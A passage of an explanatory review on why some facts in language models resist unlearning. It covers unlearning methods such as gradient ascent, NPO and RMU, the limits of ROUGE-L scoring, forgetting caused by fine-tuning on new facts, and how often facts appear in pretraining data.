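# Why Some Knowledge in Language Models Resists Removal

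## What it means for knowledge to resist change

A large language model is a program that continues text. As it learns to do this from an enormous collection of documents, its weights, the billions of adjustable numbers inside it, come to encode many facts. Developers sometimes want to remove a fact because it is private, outdated, copyrighted or dangerous. Unlearning is further training or editing meant to remove chosen knowledge from a model while keeping the rest. Some facts disappear after a few training steps, while others remain even after unlearning strong enough to damage the model.

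*Not All Data Are Unlearned Equally* (Krishnan, Reddy and Mosbach, 2025) counts how often the two parts of a fact occur near each other in Dolma, the text collection behind the open model OLMo-7B. For the fact that Paris is the capital of France, "France" and "Paris" occur together about 18.4 million times, compared with 2,103 times for the singer Measha Brueggergosman's name and "soprano", her voice type. *The Silence of the Facts* (Borisiuk, Savchenko and colleagues, 2026) draws the same contrast between the French capital and an obscure biographical detail, and applies identical unlearning procedures to popular and rare facts. In one failed case, an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama, Meta's family of open models, answered the question about France's capital with "LaBaguette". With the simplest procedure, removing popular facts damaged the model's other knowledge far more than removing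 rare ones.

The removal procedure takes a list of questions and answers, with no information about how famous each fact is, and tries to remove them all in the same way. Whatever makes the two facts behave differently must therefore already be in the model, as a result of how it learned them.

### What it takes for a model to know a fact

Text enters a model as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given the tokens so far, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and training compares those probabilities with the token that actually came next. For a continuation $y$ of a text $x$, the loss is

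$$\ell(y \mid x) = -\log p(y \mid x),$$

which is near zero when the model gave the true continuation a high probability and large when it gave a low one. An algorithm called gradient descent then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. Each time "Paris" follows "The capital of France is" in the training text, the shift makes "Paris" a little likelier there. Nobody enters the fact as a fact. It accumulates.

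Pretraining, the first and largest stage, does this over a very large text collection. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller, chosen dataset. This dataset often consists of questions with answers, in which case developers commonly compute the loss only on the answers. In *TOFU*, Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned models this way on twenty questions and answers about each of 200 fictitious authors. Because the authors are invented, the fine-tuning data are the only source of the knowledge that unlearning must later remove. This has made TOFU a common test bed for unlearning.

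The usual way to test whether a language model knows a fact is to ask a question and check the answer, but the answer can change with the wording of the question or the rule for picking tokens. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David et al., 2025) proposes a stricter definition. Each fact is written as a triple, such as (France, capital, Paris), with a list of correct answers ("Paris", "the city of Paris") and plausible wrong ones ("London", "New York"). For one wording of the question, the model's knowledge is the share of correct–incorrect pairs in which the correct answer gets the higher score. For example, two correct answers and three wrong ones make six pairs, so a model that ranks five of them correctly scores 5/6. The model's degree of knowledge of the fact is the average over all wordings.

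The scores can come from the model's output probabilities or from its hidden states, the intermediate numbers it computes. Across three models, a simple classifier applied to the hidden states detected on average 40% more knowledge, in relative terms, than the output probabilities did. So a fact that a model never states may still be stored in its weights, in which case it is suppressed rather than removed. Most unlearning experiments nonetheless use the simple question-and-answer test, so "forgotten" in their results usually means only that the model stopped giving the answer.

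### Three kinds of resistance

Knowledge can resist three different kinds of change: replacement with a new answer, accidental disruption by unrelated training, and deliberate deletion.

Knowledge editing methods overwrite a model's answer to a particular question without retraining the model. Ma, Ju and colleagues (2024), in *On the Robustness of Editing Large Language Models*, took 50 false facts that they had successfully written into a Llama chat model and had GPT-4 play a user who steered the conversation toward each one. In 38% of the conversations, the model went back to its original answer. One edit changed the model's answer for the author of *Misery* to Richard Dawkins, and the model got confused when the conversation turned to Dawkins's work as a biologist. How well an edit works also depends on the replacement. Ge, Rudzicz and Zhu (2024), in *How Well Can Knowledge Edit Methods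 Edit Perplexing Knowledge?*, found that edits like changing a British Shorthair from a kind of cat to a kind of dog are easier than edits like changing cats to a kind of plant. Resistance to overwriting is therefore an imperfect measure of how firmly the old fact is established in the model.

Accidental loss happens when developers train a model for some other purpose. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, counted the questions that a model answered correctly before such training and wrongly after it, then subtracted the number expected from lucky guessing. Across almost 30 combinations of model and training, they mostly found low to moderate forgetting, with spikes on questions about culture and general knowledge. What protects a fact from this kind of loss may have little to do with its history in pretraining. Hier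 and Obafemi-Ajayi (2026), in *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition*, followed a small sample of 43 identifier codes for biological terms that a Llama model already had right. During fine-tuning on similar codes, those absent from the fine-tuning data were more likely to go wrong than those included. The model's partial knowledge beforehand was the best predictor of how fast it learned new codes, while resistance to loss depended on whether the training repeated the fact. Some accidental loss is also temporary. In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (2026), recall of old facts collapsed during training on new ones and then recovered, although the model never saw the old facts again.

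Deliberate deletion aims for a model that behaves as if it had never seen the chosen material. In principle, the best method is to retrain from scratch without that material, but this usually costs too much. Unlearning methods try to approximate the result with less computation, but the same algorithm succeeds with some items and fails with others. *A Mechanistic Perspective and Circuit-Guided Difficulty Metric for Unlearning* (2026) traces this disparity to the model's internal structure.

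Knowledge can resist one of these kinds of change without resisting the others. Unrelated training doesn't target any particular fact, so a model that retains a fact through such training might still lose it quickly when every update is meant to remove it. Evidence about editing or accidental loss therefore needs further argument before it can support a claim about deletion.

### How the standard methods delete

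Deliberate unlearning starts from two collections. The forget set holds the facts to remove, and the retain set holds examples that must survive. The general objective, as Krishnan and colleagues set it out, is to minimise a sum:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}} + \alpha \, \mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}$$

The forget loss falls as the model gets worse on the forget set, while the retain loss is low when the model still performs well on the retain set. The weight $\alpha$ sets how much the retain loss counts relative to the forget loss. The methods differ mostly in which forget loss they use.

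Gradient ascent flips the sign of the ordinary training loss on the forget set, so that each step makes the correct answers less likely. In its pure form it has no retain term. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, explain that it tends to wreck models because the flipped loss has no lower bound. Even when the probability of a correct answer is already close to zero, the next step can move the model as far as the last one did. The model drifts steadily away from where it started and ends up producing gibberish.

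Gradient difference keeps the negated loss on the forget set and adds the ordinary loss on the retain set, which helps preserve the knowledge that should remain in the model. Maini and colleagues pair each forget example with one random retain example to limit computation. They found that methods with a retain term did better than gradient ascent alone.

Negative preference optimisation (NPO) changes the push itself. It compares the probability that the current model gives an unwanted answer, $\pi_\theta$, with the probability that the original model gave it, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and minimises

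$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NPO}} = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\left(1 + \left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right)^{\beta}\right)\right],$$

where the average runs over the forget set and $\beta$ is a constant. Writing $r$ for the ratio, the gradient equals that of gradient ascent times $2r^\beta/(1+r^\beta)$. At the start $r$ is 1 and so is this factor. With $\beta = 1$, by the time the answer's probability has dropped to a tenth of its original value, the factor is down to about 0.18. The push fades as the fact does, and Zhang and colleagues prove, in a simplified setting, that the slide toward collapse is exponentially slower than under gradient ascent.

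Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) targets a model's hidden states instead of its output probabilities. On forget examples, it pushes the hidden states toward a fixed random vector, $c\mathbf{u}$, where $c$ sets the vector's length. On retain examples, it penalises any distance from the original model's hidden states. This is meant to give later layers noise whenever the unwanted topic comes up.

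Refusal training is a form of overwriting that uses the ordinary loss but treats "I don't know" or some variant as the correct answer to every forget question. When Krishnan and colleagues tried it on small models they had trained on invented biographies, the models could still complete the biographies almost perfectly.

### ROUGE-L, the usual score

Most of these studies measure forgetting with ROUGE-L, which finds the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order, though not necessarily side by side, in both the model's answer and a reference answer. The recall version divides the length of that sequence by the length of the reference. A score of 1 means the model's answer contains every word of the reference in order, and 0 means it contains none of them.

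For a one-word reference such as "Paris", this works much like marking the answer right or wrong. With a longer reference, a wrong answer can still score high. One TOFU answer reads "Carmen Montenegro predominantly writes in the genre of Historical Fiction". A model that produced the same sentence with "Romance" in place of "Historical Fiction" would match eight of the ten words and score 0.8, even though it got the only fact in the sentence wrong. Llama-2-7B scored 0.36 on the TOFU authors before it was trained on any text about them, presumably by reusing words from the questions.

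ROUGE-L also measures only the wording of a model's output. In *Towards Effective Evaluations and Comparisons for LLM Unlearning Methods*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2024) tested whether scores taken right after unlearning still corresponded to scores taken after attempts to recover the knowledge. Of the three metrics they compared in detail, ROUGE-L showed the weakest correspondence when the attempt was a little further training. They prefer extraction strength, which measures how little of an answer a model needs before it can complete the rest. A low ROUGE-L score is therefore good evidence that a model has stopped saying something, but only weak evidence that the knowledge is gone.

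### Why forgetting has a price

Any unlearning method can reach a forget score of zero by destroying the model, so a method must also be judged by its collateral damage, the loss of knowledge outside the forget set. Each run has two results, a forget score and a retain score. Running the method at several strengths and plotting these pairs gives a trade-off curve. *Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning in LLMs* (2025) summarises this curve by the area under it, where a larger area means the model retains more knowledge for the same amount of forgetting.

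A single point on the curve can be badly misleading. Borisiuk and colleagues first fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on all 11,600 facts in their benchmark, so it started out near perfect on both rare and popular facts. They then tried to remove either the rarest tenth or the most popular tenth. The ROUGE-L scores were as follows.

| Method | Rare facts: forget score | Rare facts: retain score | Popular facts: forget score | Popular facts: retain score |
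|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.969 | 0.989 | 1.000 | 0.989 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.633 | 0.867 | 0.191 | 0.409 |
| Gradient difference | 0.852 | 0.978 | 0.998 | 0.990 |
| NPO | 0.763 | 0.936 | 0.411 | 0.831 |
| RMU | 0.726 | 0.622 | 0.882 | 0.596 |

Forget scores from two runs are directly comparable only when the runs retain similar amounts of other knowledge. Popular facts look much easier to delete under gradient ascent, with a forget score of 0.191 against 0.633 for rare facts, but the popular run also destroyed more than half of the retained knowledge. The RMU row allows a fairer comparison because the retain scores nearly match. At about 0.6 retention, popular facts had dropped by 0.118 and rare ones by 0.243, so popular facts resisted removal more under RMU. This does not hold for every method. In a gentler NPO run on a larger forget set, retention was 0.988 for rare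 facts and 0.985 for popular ones, and the forget scores were also close, at 0.954 and 0.942.

Stickiness is how strongly a piece of knowledge resists change or removal for a given amount of damage to other knowledge. Holding that damage fixed is difficult because small changes in the settings can take a method from doing almost nothing to ruining the model. When Borisiuk and colleagues doubled the size of the gradient ascent steps on the rarest 15% of facts, the forget score fell from 0.941 to 0.021 and the retain score from 0.985 to 0.038.

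Wang and colleagues get around this by blending the weights from before and after unlearning. They move as far toward the unlearned weights as they can while keeping a set share of the original retain score, then compare how much of the forget set remains. *GRU* (2025) applies the same calibration with thresholds of 85%, 90% and 95%. The ranking of methods can still depend on the model. With a forget set of 1% of TOFU, NPO left an extraction strength of 0.126 on the small model Phi-1.5, while gradient ascent left 0.375. On Llama-2-7B, gradient ascent did better, leaving 0.133 compared with 0.254 for NPO. A claim that a fact is hard to remove is thus always relative to a method and a model. *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) notes that most experiments use models with fewer than 10 billion parameters.

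There are four main proposals for why one fact should be harder to remove than another. The simplest is frequency, the proposal that a fact is harder to remove if it appears more often in the pretraining text, because more training updates have reinforced it. The second is redundancy across phrasings, in which a fact stated in many different ways can be reached by many routes, and unlearning may close only a few of them. The third is entanglement, in which a fact is hard to remove alone because it shares text, internal representations or logical links with knowledge worth keeping. The fourth is memorisation strength, which concerns the model more than the data. On this proposal, the facts a model produces most confidently and consistently before unlearning will be the hardest to remove. The capital of France plausibly scores high on all four, so that example alone cannot distinguish between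 them.

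## What happens when fine-tuning teaches facts the model did not know

Fine-tuning can accidentally remove facts that are hard to delete deliberately. Developers routinely fine-tune models on question-answer pairs, and some of the answers are new to the model. As the model learns them, it starts to give wrong answers to other questions it used to get right, even though those questions aren't in the training data. If this also happens to the best-known facts, their resistance to deletion can't be a general resistance to change.

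### Sorting facts by how well a model knows them

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, ran the founding experiment on PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized Google model. They took their questions from EntityQuestions, a dataset of simple questions built from Wikidata, a public database. To find out which facts the model already knew, they asked each question with ten different prompts, each starting with four randomly chosen examples of the same kind of question. For each prompt they recorded one greedy answer, in which the model always picks the most probable next token, and 16 sampled answers, in which it picks tokens partly at random. They used these answers to sort the facts into four categories.

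| Category | Answers before fine-tuning | Example question | Correct answer | Share of facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | Every greedy answer is correct | Who founded Science of Mind? | Ernest Holmes | 24% |
| MaybeKnown | Some greedy answers are correct | What is the capital of Toledo District? | Punta Gorda | 23% |
| WeaklyKnown | No greedy answer is correct, but some sampled ones are | What kind of work does Scott McGrew do? | Journalist | 17% |
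| Unknown | No answer of either kind is correct | Where is Benedict located? | Hubbard County | 36% |

The boundaries are approximate, since ten other prompts could move a fact into a neighbouring category. The Unknown label seems reliable, though. When the researchers fine-tuned models on one category at a time, none got more than 3.2% of the Unknown test questions right.

### New facts are slow to learn and costly once learned

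The main experiment used training sets with different shares of Unknown facts. No subject or answer in the training data appeared in the test data, so the model had to answer the test questions from what it had learned in pretraining.

The model learned the Known examples (the first three categories together) quickly and the Unknown ones much more slowly. Test accuracy peaked after five to ten epochs (passes through the training data), when the model had learned most of the Known examples but only a few of the Unknown ones. Up to that point, leaving the Unknown examples out of the training set hardly changed test accuracy. After 50 epochs, when the model answered every training question correctly, the Unknown examples had clearly lowered test accuracy, and it fell further when the training set contained more of them.

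A linear equation describes the effect fairly well:

$$\text{Accuracy} = 36.9 + 7.3\,\frac{N_{\text{known}}}{|D|} - 8.3\,\frac{N_{\text{unknown}}}{|D|}.$$

Here $N_{\text{known}}$ and $N_{\text{unknown}}$ count the training examples of each type that the model has learned so far, and $|D|$ is the size of the training set. The equation accounts for 86% of the variation in test accuracy. If half the training set is Unknown, learning that whole half should lower accuracy by 8.3 × 0.5, or about 4 percentage points. In the actual run, accuracy fell from 43.0% at its peak to 38.8% at the end. Learning Unknown facts also lowered accuracy on kinds of question absent from the training data, such as who founded a company, but the effect was smaller, with a coefficient of −3.0.

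These averages understate how much accuracy can fall on the best-known facts, because the test set contains many questions that the model could never answer. A model trained only on Unknown facts answered 95.6% of the HighlyKnown questions correctly at its accuracy peak, but only 55.8% by the end of training. Long training alone can't explain this drop, since a model trained only on HighlyKnown facts for the same 50 epochs finished at 98.4%.

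Gekhman and colleagues suspected that repeatedly rewarding the model for answers it had no basis for made it more inclined to make answers up. To test a remedy, they replaced the answers to the Unknown training questions with "I don't know". Accuracy on the questions that the model then answered stayed at 61.8% from the peak to the end of training. But the model answered only 58.7% of the questions at the peak and 55.6% at the end, so it got about 36% and then 34% of all questions right, fewer than the ordinary fine-tuned model at either point. Presumably, the new labels made the model refuse some questions it would have answered correctly, as well as some it would have answered wrongly.

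These results all came from a single model. In *Gradual Learning*, Li, Fu and colleagues (2024) later applied the same categories to Qwen2-7B and LLaMA3-8B, and fine-tuned them only on MaybeKnown facts. About 21% of Qwen's HighlyKnown facts and 14% of Llama's dropped to a lower category. These figures overstate the loss, because a single wrong greedy answer out of ten is enough to move a fact down, and some facts change category whenever the prompts change. Still, they suggest that training even on partly known facts can make a model less reliable on well-known ones.

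### Why the old facts go before the new ones arrive

In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) studied the mismatch in speed with a much smaller model whose whole training history they controlled. They trained it on biographies of 64,000 invented people, each with six attributes such as a birthplace and an employer. The baseline was the loss of a hypothetical model that knew how common each birthplace was but nothing about any individual. The trained model did worse than this baseline on people it had never encountered, because it confidently gave them wrong birthplaces and employers.

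Fine-tuning on new people therefore first has to correct the model's false confidence. This takes many steps, each of which also changes weights that hold facts about the original people. Performance on the original people collapsed within the first few hundred steps, before the model had learned much about the new ones. Larger groups of new people made the collapse worse. Mixing some of the original biographies into the training data reduced the final damage but did not prevent the early drop.

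Zucchet and colleagues looked for the damage in the network's two main kinds of layer. Attention layers move information between tokens, for example from a person's name to the place in the text where the answer must appear. Feed-forward layers process each token position separately, and previous research suggests that they work much like a lookup table from names to facts. The attention patterns changed very little while the model lost the old facts. A toy network with one hidden layer and no attention, trained to link 8,192 random keys to 30 possible values, lost its old pairs in much the same way. The damage is therefore more likely to be in the feed-forward layers.

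Novelty also seems to matter more than further training itself. When the researchers fine-tuned a model on people who appeared only rarely in its original training data, there was no sudden collapse, and accuracy on those people rose from about 50% to nearly 70%.

### Learning new facts without losing old ones

Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, returned to real facts and full-sized pretrained models. In their main experiment, they fine-tuned Qwen 2.5-1.5B on 8,000 HighlyKnown and 8,000 Unknown facts and tested it on other HighlyKnown facts. Accuracy on these held-out facts peaked at 93%, then fell by about 15 points as the model learned the Unknown facts. When the training data contained no Unknown facts, accuracy finished at about 96%. Two larger models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, scored 11 to 12 points lower when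 trained with Unknown facts than without them.

Fine-tuning did more damage to facts that the model knew less firmly. It lowered the small model's accuracy by about 13 points on held-out HighlyKnown facts and about 21 points on MaybeKnown facts. The model rarely got WeaklyKnown facts right even before fine-tuning, and, oddly, training on HighlyKnown facts alone lowered accuracy on them more than training on the full mixture did.

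Kaplan and colleagues then tried updating only some of the weights. The table gives the small model's final accuracy in each case.

| Weights updated | Unknown training facts | HighlyKnown training facts | Held-out HighlyKnown facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention layers only | 1.0% | 94.6% | 93.1% |
| Feed-forward layers only | 94.1% | 99.7% | 78.2% |
| All weights | 94.6% | 99.0% | 78.0% |
| All weights, no Unknown facts in training | – | 99.9% | 95.8% |

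Training only the attention layers protected the old facts by preventing the model from learning the new ones. The model still learned the question-and-answer format, which is enough if a developer only wants to change how a model responds. In larger models, with 7 to 8 billion parameters, training all the attention weights still allowed the models to learn enough new facts to cause forgetting. The old facts were protected only when the researchers trained a single type of attention weight.

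A method called self-distillation let the small model learn new facts and keep old ones. The researchers first trained the model for one epoch on HighlyKnown facts, so that it learned the format, and saved a copy. They then trained it on the full mixture while penalising any departure from the copy's output probabilities. Leaving out a scaling constant, the loss was

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}\left[\mathrm{KL}\left(p_{\text{copy}} \,\|\, p_{\text{model}}\right)\right].$$

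The first term is the ordinary training loss. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they move apart. $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. With self-distillation, accuracy on held-out facts finished at 90.8%, about 2 points below its peak, and the model still learned 93.4% of the Unknown facts. Held-out accuracy was much lower, between 80% and 83%, with methods that restrained the weights instead of the outputs.

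The benefit also appeared with more ordinary training data. With 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a dataset of instructions and responses, held-out factual accuracy fell 7.4 points from its peak under standard fine-tuning and 1.7 points under self-distillation. The test used only 229 facts, so each fact counts for about 0.4 points.

### A habit, a lack of room, or interference

Kaplan and colleagues compared three explanations for the forgetting. The model might be learning a habit of answering without a basis, as in the earlier proposal. It might be running out of capacity, so that new facts push out old ones. Or new facts might interfere with old facts whose subjects the model represents similarly. Learning facts about subjects that resemble nothing the model knows should still cause forgetting if either of the first two explanations is right, but should cause little if the third is.

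In one experiment, researchers taught Qwen 2.5-1.5B which country each of many invented places belongs to. Some places had names made from pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena", from Bergamo and Pasadena. Others had random identifiers, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". Both sets used the same question format and had real countries as answers, and the model learned all the new facts. Training on a million facts about places with realistic names lowered accuracy on held-out facts by 39 points from its peak. With random identifiers, the drop was 0 to 4 points at every scale from a thousand facts to a million.

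Limited storage can't explain this difference, because both sets contain the same number of facts. The facts also need little storage. Recording one of about 200 countries takes less than eight bits, so a million such choices take about a megabyte, in a model with 1.5 billion weights. The experiment doesn't test what happens when a model is nearly full.

The result is also evidence against the explanation that the model learns a general habit of making answers up, since both sets train it to answer questions about places it has never encountered. The model could still have learned a narrower habit that spreads only to similar-looking questions. Such a habit would produce much the same pattern and would be hard to distinguish from interference.

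Kaplan and colleagues also tested whether the degree of similarity matters. They replaced one or two tokens in each name-like place with tokens from the identifiers, which gave four levels of resemblance. Before fine-tuning, they measured the cosine similarity between the model's hidden states for each kind of invented place and its hidden states for real cities. A cosine similarity of 1 means two vectors point in the same direction. They then taught the model 10,000 facts of each kind.

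| Kind of invented place | Similarity to real cities | Drop on held-out facts, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Random identifier | 0.45 | 2.1 |
| Name-like, two tokens replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 |
| Name-like, one token replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 |
| Name-like | 0.71 | 10.3 |

Forgetting rose with similarity at every step. Changing the answers had little effect on it. In runs with a million facts, replacing the real countries with invented country names or random labels left the drop at 38 to 41 points for name-like places and about 4 points for identifiers.

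### How learning about Bergadena can change the answer for Milan

Kaplan and colleagues explain this pattern by treating the model's factual knowledge as an associative memory, a store that returns an answer when given a subject. In the simplest version the store is a matrix. Each subject $x$ has a key $k_x$, the vector that the model computes from the subject's name, and each answer $y$ has a vector $u_y$. Storing a set of facts means adding up one term per subject:

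$$W = \sum_x u_{f(x)}\, k_x^\top,$$

where $f(x)$ is the correct answer for $x$. The score of a candidate answer is $s_y(x) = u_y^\top W k_x$, and the model gives the answer with the highest score. If all the keys were at right angles to one another, a question about Milan would retrieve the Milan term and nothing else. Real keys overlap, so each question also picks up a little of every similar subject.

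Suppose fine-tuning now teaches a new fact with subject $x_j$ and answer $a_j$, such as Bergadena and Greece. One step of gradient descent adds

$$\Delta W_j = \eta\,(u_{a_j} - \bar{u}_j)\,k_{x_j}^\top$$

to the matrix. The learning rate $\eta$ sets the size of the step, and $\bar{u}_j$ is the average of the answer vectors, weighted by the probabilities that the model currently gives them. The step therefore raises the score of Greece for Bergadena and lowers the scores of whatever the model predicted before. For an old subject $x_h$, such as Milan, the same step changes the score of answer $y$ by

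$$\eta\,\langle u_y,\, u_{a_j} - \bar{u}_j\rangle \cdot \rho_{jh}, \qquad \rho_{jh} = \langle k_{x_j}, k_{x_h}\rangle.$$

The first factor depends on the answers, and the second depends only on how much the two keys overlap. Bergadena's key overlaps a good deal with Milan's, so teaching the model that Bergadena is in Greece also raises Greece's score for Milan. With a random identifier in place of Bergadena, the first factor is just as large, but the keys hardly overlap, so Milan's scores hardly change. The model forgets Milan's country when Greece, or any other wrong answer, scores higher than Italy.

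With many new facts the pushes point towards different countries and largely cancel out. What remains behaves like random noise, and its variance grows with $S_h = \sum_j \rho_{jh}^2$, the number of new facts times their average squared overlap with the old subject. This leads to an approximate rule, in which the old fact's safety depends on a single ratio:

$$R_h = \frac{\sqrt{d}\; m_h}{\eta\,\sqrt{S_h}}.$$

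Here $m_h$ is the margin by which the correct answer led before fine-tuning, and $d$ is the length of the key vectors. The larger the ratio, the less likely the model is to forget the fact. Forgetting should rise with the number of new facts, their similarity to the old one and the learning rate, and fall as the original margin grows. The heavier losses among MaybeKnown facts fit the prediction about the margin. The account also explains why self-distillation works better than restraining the weights. Interference changes the scores of answers, and self-distillation penalises those changes directly, while a limit on the total change in the weights is the same regardless of which old facts are at risk.

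Kaplan and colleagues present the rule as a guide to which facts will be forgotten more, and it doesn't support much beyond that. With the similarities they measured, a million identifiers give an $S_h$ of at least 200,000. Ten thousand name-like places would give at most 10,000, even if their keys matched Milan's exactly. By this rule, the identifiers should have caused more forgetting, but they caused at most 4 points of it, compared with 10.3 for the places. The overlap that causes forgetting must be much smaller for identifiers than the raw similarity suggests, perhaps because part of that similarity is common to all the model's inputs.

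### Fragile in company, hard to remove alone

These experiments show that a model can lose facts it answered correctly with every prompt, even when the training never mentions them. This is consistent with the evidence that popular facts resist deletion, because a fact can be easy to damage along with related facts and still be hard to remove alone. Stickiness is resistance to removal at a fixed level of damage to other knowledge, and accidental forgetting doesn't limit that damage. For example, teaching a model about a million invented places damages what it knows about Milan and many other cities.

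The associative-memory account suggests that trying to make a model forget one city's country would also disturb its answers for similar cities. Gradient ascent reverses the sign of the update, which reverses the update's effect on a similar city such as Milan but doesn't make that effect smaller. This prediction comes from a simplified model of memory, and Kaplan and colleagues did not test unlearning.

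### Lost, or only out of reach

A wrong answer after fine-tuning does not show whether the fact is gone or only suppressed. Gekhman and colleagues did not settle this question and counted both cases as hallucinations, meaning confident false answers. Kaplan and colleagues also allow that interference may impair a model's access to a fact without erasing it.

Some forgetting is clearly only suppression. Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, argue that the first steps of training on a new task often disrupt how a model applies its knowledge but leave the knowledge in place. *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* describes in detail how this can happen. Its main experiment trained a small model on two groups of invented people, with the first group's attributes drawn from one half of the possible answers and the second group's from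 the other half. It then fine-tuned the model on new people whose attributes all came from the second half. Recall for the first group fell to 12%, yet for 86% of the facts about that group, the correct answer still ranked first among the answers in its own half. Fine-tuning had raised the whole second half of the answers above the first, rather than making the model confuse one person's birthplace with another's.

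Recall of the old facts collapses suddenly because every new fact initially requires the same correction, towards attributes in the second half, and the model can learn this shared correction much faster than any single fact. The correction shifts the hidden states for all the old facts together. Once the model has learned the new facts individually, the shift interferes and training reverses most of it, so recall of the old facts partly returns. Meanwhile, small changes specific to each old fact accumulate and cause a slower loss that does not reverse. When the new people's attributes came from both halves, only the slow loss occurred.

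The same experiment on OLMo 2 1B, a pretrained language model, gave mixed results. Recall of old facts returned by itself when the new facts were about invented people with random attributes, but not when they were about real products and their manufacturers. This is apparently because the type of product helps predict the manufacturer, so the common shift stays useful. Most of the old facts could still be recovered in the product case.

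It is less clear whether the losses in Kaplan and colleagues' experiments are reversible in this way. The hidden states for held-out subjects shifted together, but they also moved relative to one another, and this relative movement was much smaller under self-distillation. That looks more like the slow, specific kind of damage, although it doesn't prove that the model had lost the facts.

O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026), in *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, looked for traces of facts that a model had stopped using. They taught Qwen3-4B twenty invented facts one after another. By the end, the model could answer only 1% of the questions about earlier facts if each fact had been taught by repeating one statement, compared with 46% if each had been taught with 24 varied examples. The difference came from how the later facts were taught. In a separate test with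 ten later facts, varied examples for those facts raised accuracy on an earlier fact by about 38 points, while varied examples for the earlier fact itself had no clear effect. Repeating one statement also changes the weights more, which may account for part of the gap.

In the runs with repeated statements, the model failed every question about an earlier fact in 54 cases. In the median case, a plain statement of the fact still kept 69% of the increase in probability it had gained from the original training. About two-thirds of the wrong answers contained material from a fact taught later, so the newer fact may have interfered with the older one. O'Neill and colleagues call this evidence indirect. It rests on the probability of one sentence per fact, and they did not show that the missing answers could be recovered. The model's scores on general tests had also declined, so some of the failures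 may reflect broader damage.

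## How often a fact appeared in pretraining

The simplest proposed explanation for why some facts resist removal is that they appeared often in pretraining. To test this, researchers need to know how often each fact appeared, but most developers keep their training text secret. Researchers also need frequent and rare facts that are otherwise similar, which are hard to find because famous facts differ from obscure ones in many other ways.

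### Counting the documents behind a fact

A small share of facts appears very often in web text, and most appear rarely. Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026) describe this distribution as close to a power law in *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, a survey of research on rarely mentioned facts. Researchers call the rare facts the long tail.

Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, measured how the frequency of a fact in pretraining data affects whether models know it. They ran an entity linker, a program that recognises mentions of particular people, places and things, over 2.1 terabytes of text, including the collections used to train two families of open models, BLOOM and GPT-Neo. For each quiz question, they picked one entity from the question and one from the answer and counted the documents that mention both. For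 "In what city was the poet Dante born?", they counted documents that mention both Dante and Florence.

A document can mention Dante and Florence without saying that Dante was born there. To see how often this happens, the researchers took 300 questions from TriviaQA, a collection of trivia questions, and read one randomly chosen document for each. A third of the documents contained enough information to answer the question, and another 27% contained something relevant. Counts of documents that mention both terms are therefore a rough guide to how often the text states a fact.

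Even so, the document counts predicted accuracy well. The largest BLOOM model, with 176 billion parameters, correctly answered about 25% of the questions with around ten relevant documents and more than 55% of those with around 10,000. The researchers extrapolated that a model would need about a quadrillion parameters to do well on the rarest questions. Both the scores and the extrapolation are dated, since they come from 2022-era models answering from memory alone. The pattern has held up better, and Badhe and colleagues still describe the gains from larger models as concentrated on frequent facts.

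Kandpal and colleagues found evidence that questions about rare facts aren't inherently harder. In another set of questions, human annotators who could read the background text were most accurate on those with the fewest relevant documents.

The researchers also tested the causal claim directly by training a 4.8-billion-parameter model twice. They trained the first version on C4, a large collection of English web pages. For the second, they grouped TriviaQA questions by how many relevant documents C4 contained, chose 100 questions from each group, and deleted every document relevant to those questions, which removed about 30% of C4. The deletion made little difference on questions that originally had few relevant documents, because both versions did poorly on them. The second version did much worse than the first on questions that originally had many. It was also trained for 30% fewer steps,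 which may explain a little of the gap.

This shows that a model's knowledge of a fact depends on the documents about it. It doesn't show that the number of repetitions is what matters, because deleting every document about a fact also removes every phrasing of it and all the surrounding material.

### Why frequent facts might not be hard to remove

Badhe and colleagues explain the long tail by noting that the expected training update in favour of a fact is proportional to the fact's share of the text. A rare fact gets few updates, and later training on other material can overwrite them. A frequent fact soon appears again, and the new update restores some of what was lost.

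A fact that appears often in pretraining isn't necessarily hard to delete, because the updates shrink as the model learns it. When "Paris" is the next token in the training text, gradient descent raises its score in proportion to $1 - p$, where $p$ is the probability the model already gave it. The increase is fifty times as large at $p = 0.5$ as at $p = 0.99$. Once a model predicts a fact with near certainty, another million repetitions may add very little.

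A fact could also survive pretraining only because the model keeps relearning it from repeated mentions in the text. Unlearning stops this repetition, and the fact might then be as easy to remove as any other. Accuracy after pretraining therefore isn't enough to show whether frequency makes facts harder to remove, and researchers have to test this by trying to remove them.

### Invented people with one biography or ten

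Krishnan and colleagues first tested this with invented people, so they could set the frequencies themselves. They generated 10,000 people and described each in six sentences, covering birthday, birth city, university, field of study, employer and the employer's city. About a sixth of the people had ten biographies each in the training text (the high-count group), and another sixth had one each (the low-count group). Half the people served as the retain set, and the researchers kept the rest out of unlearning entirely to measure collateral damage.

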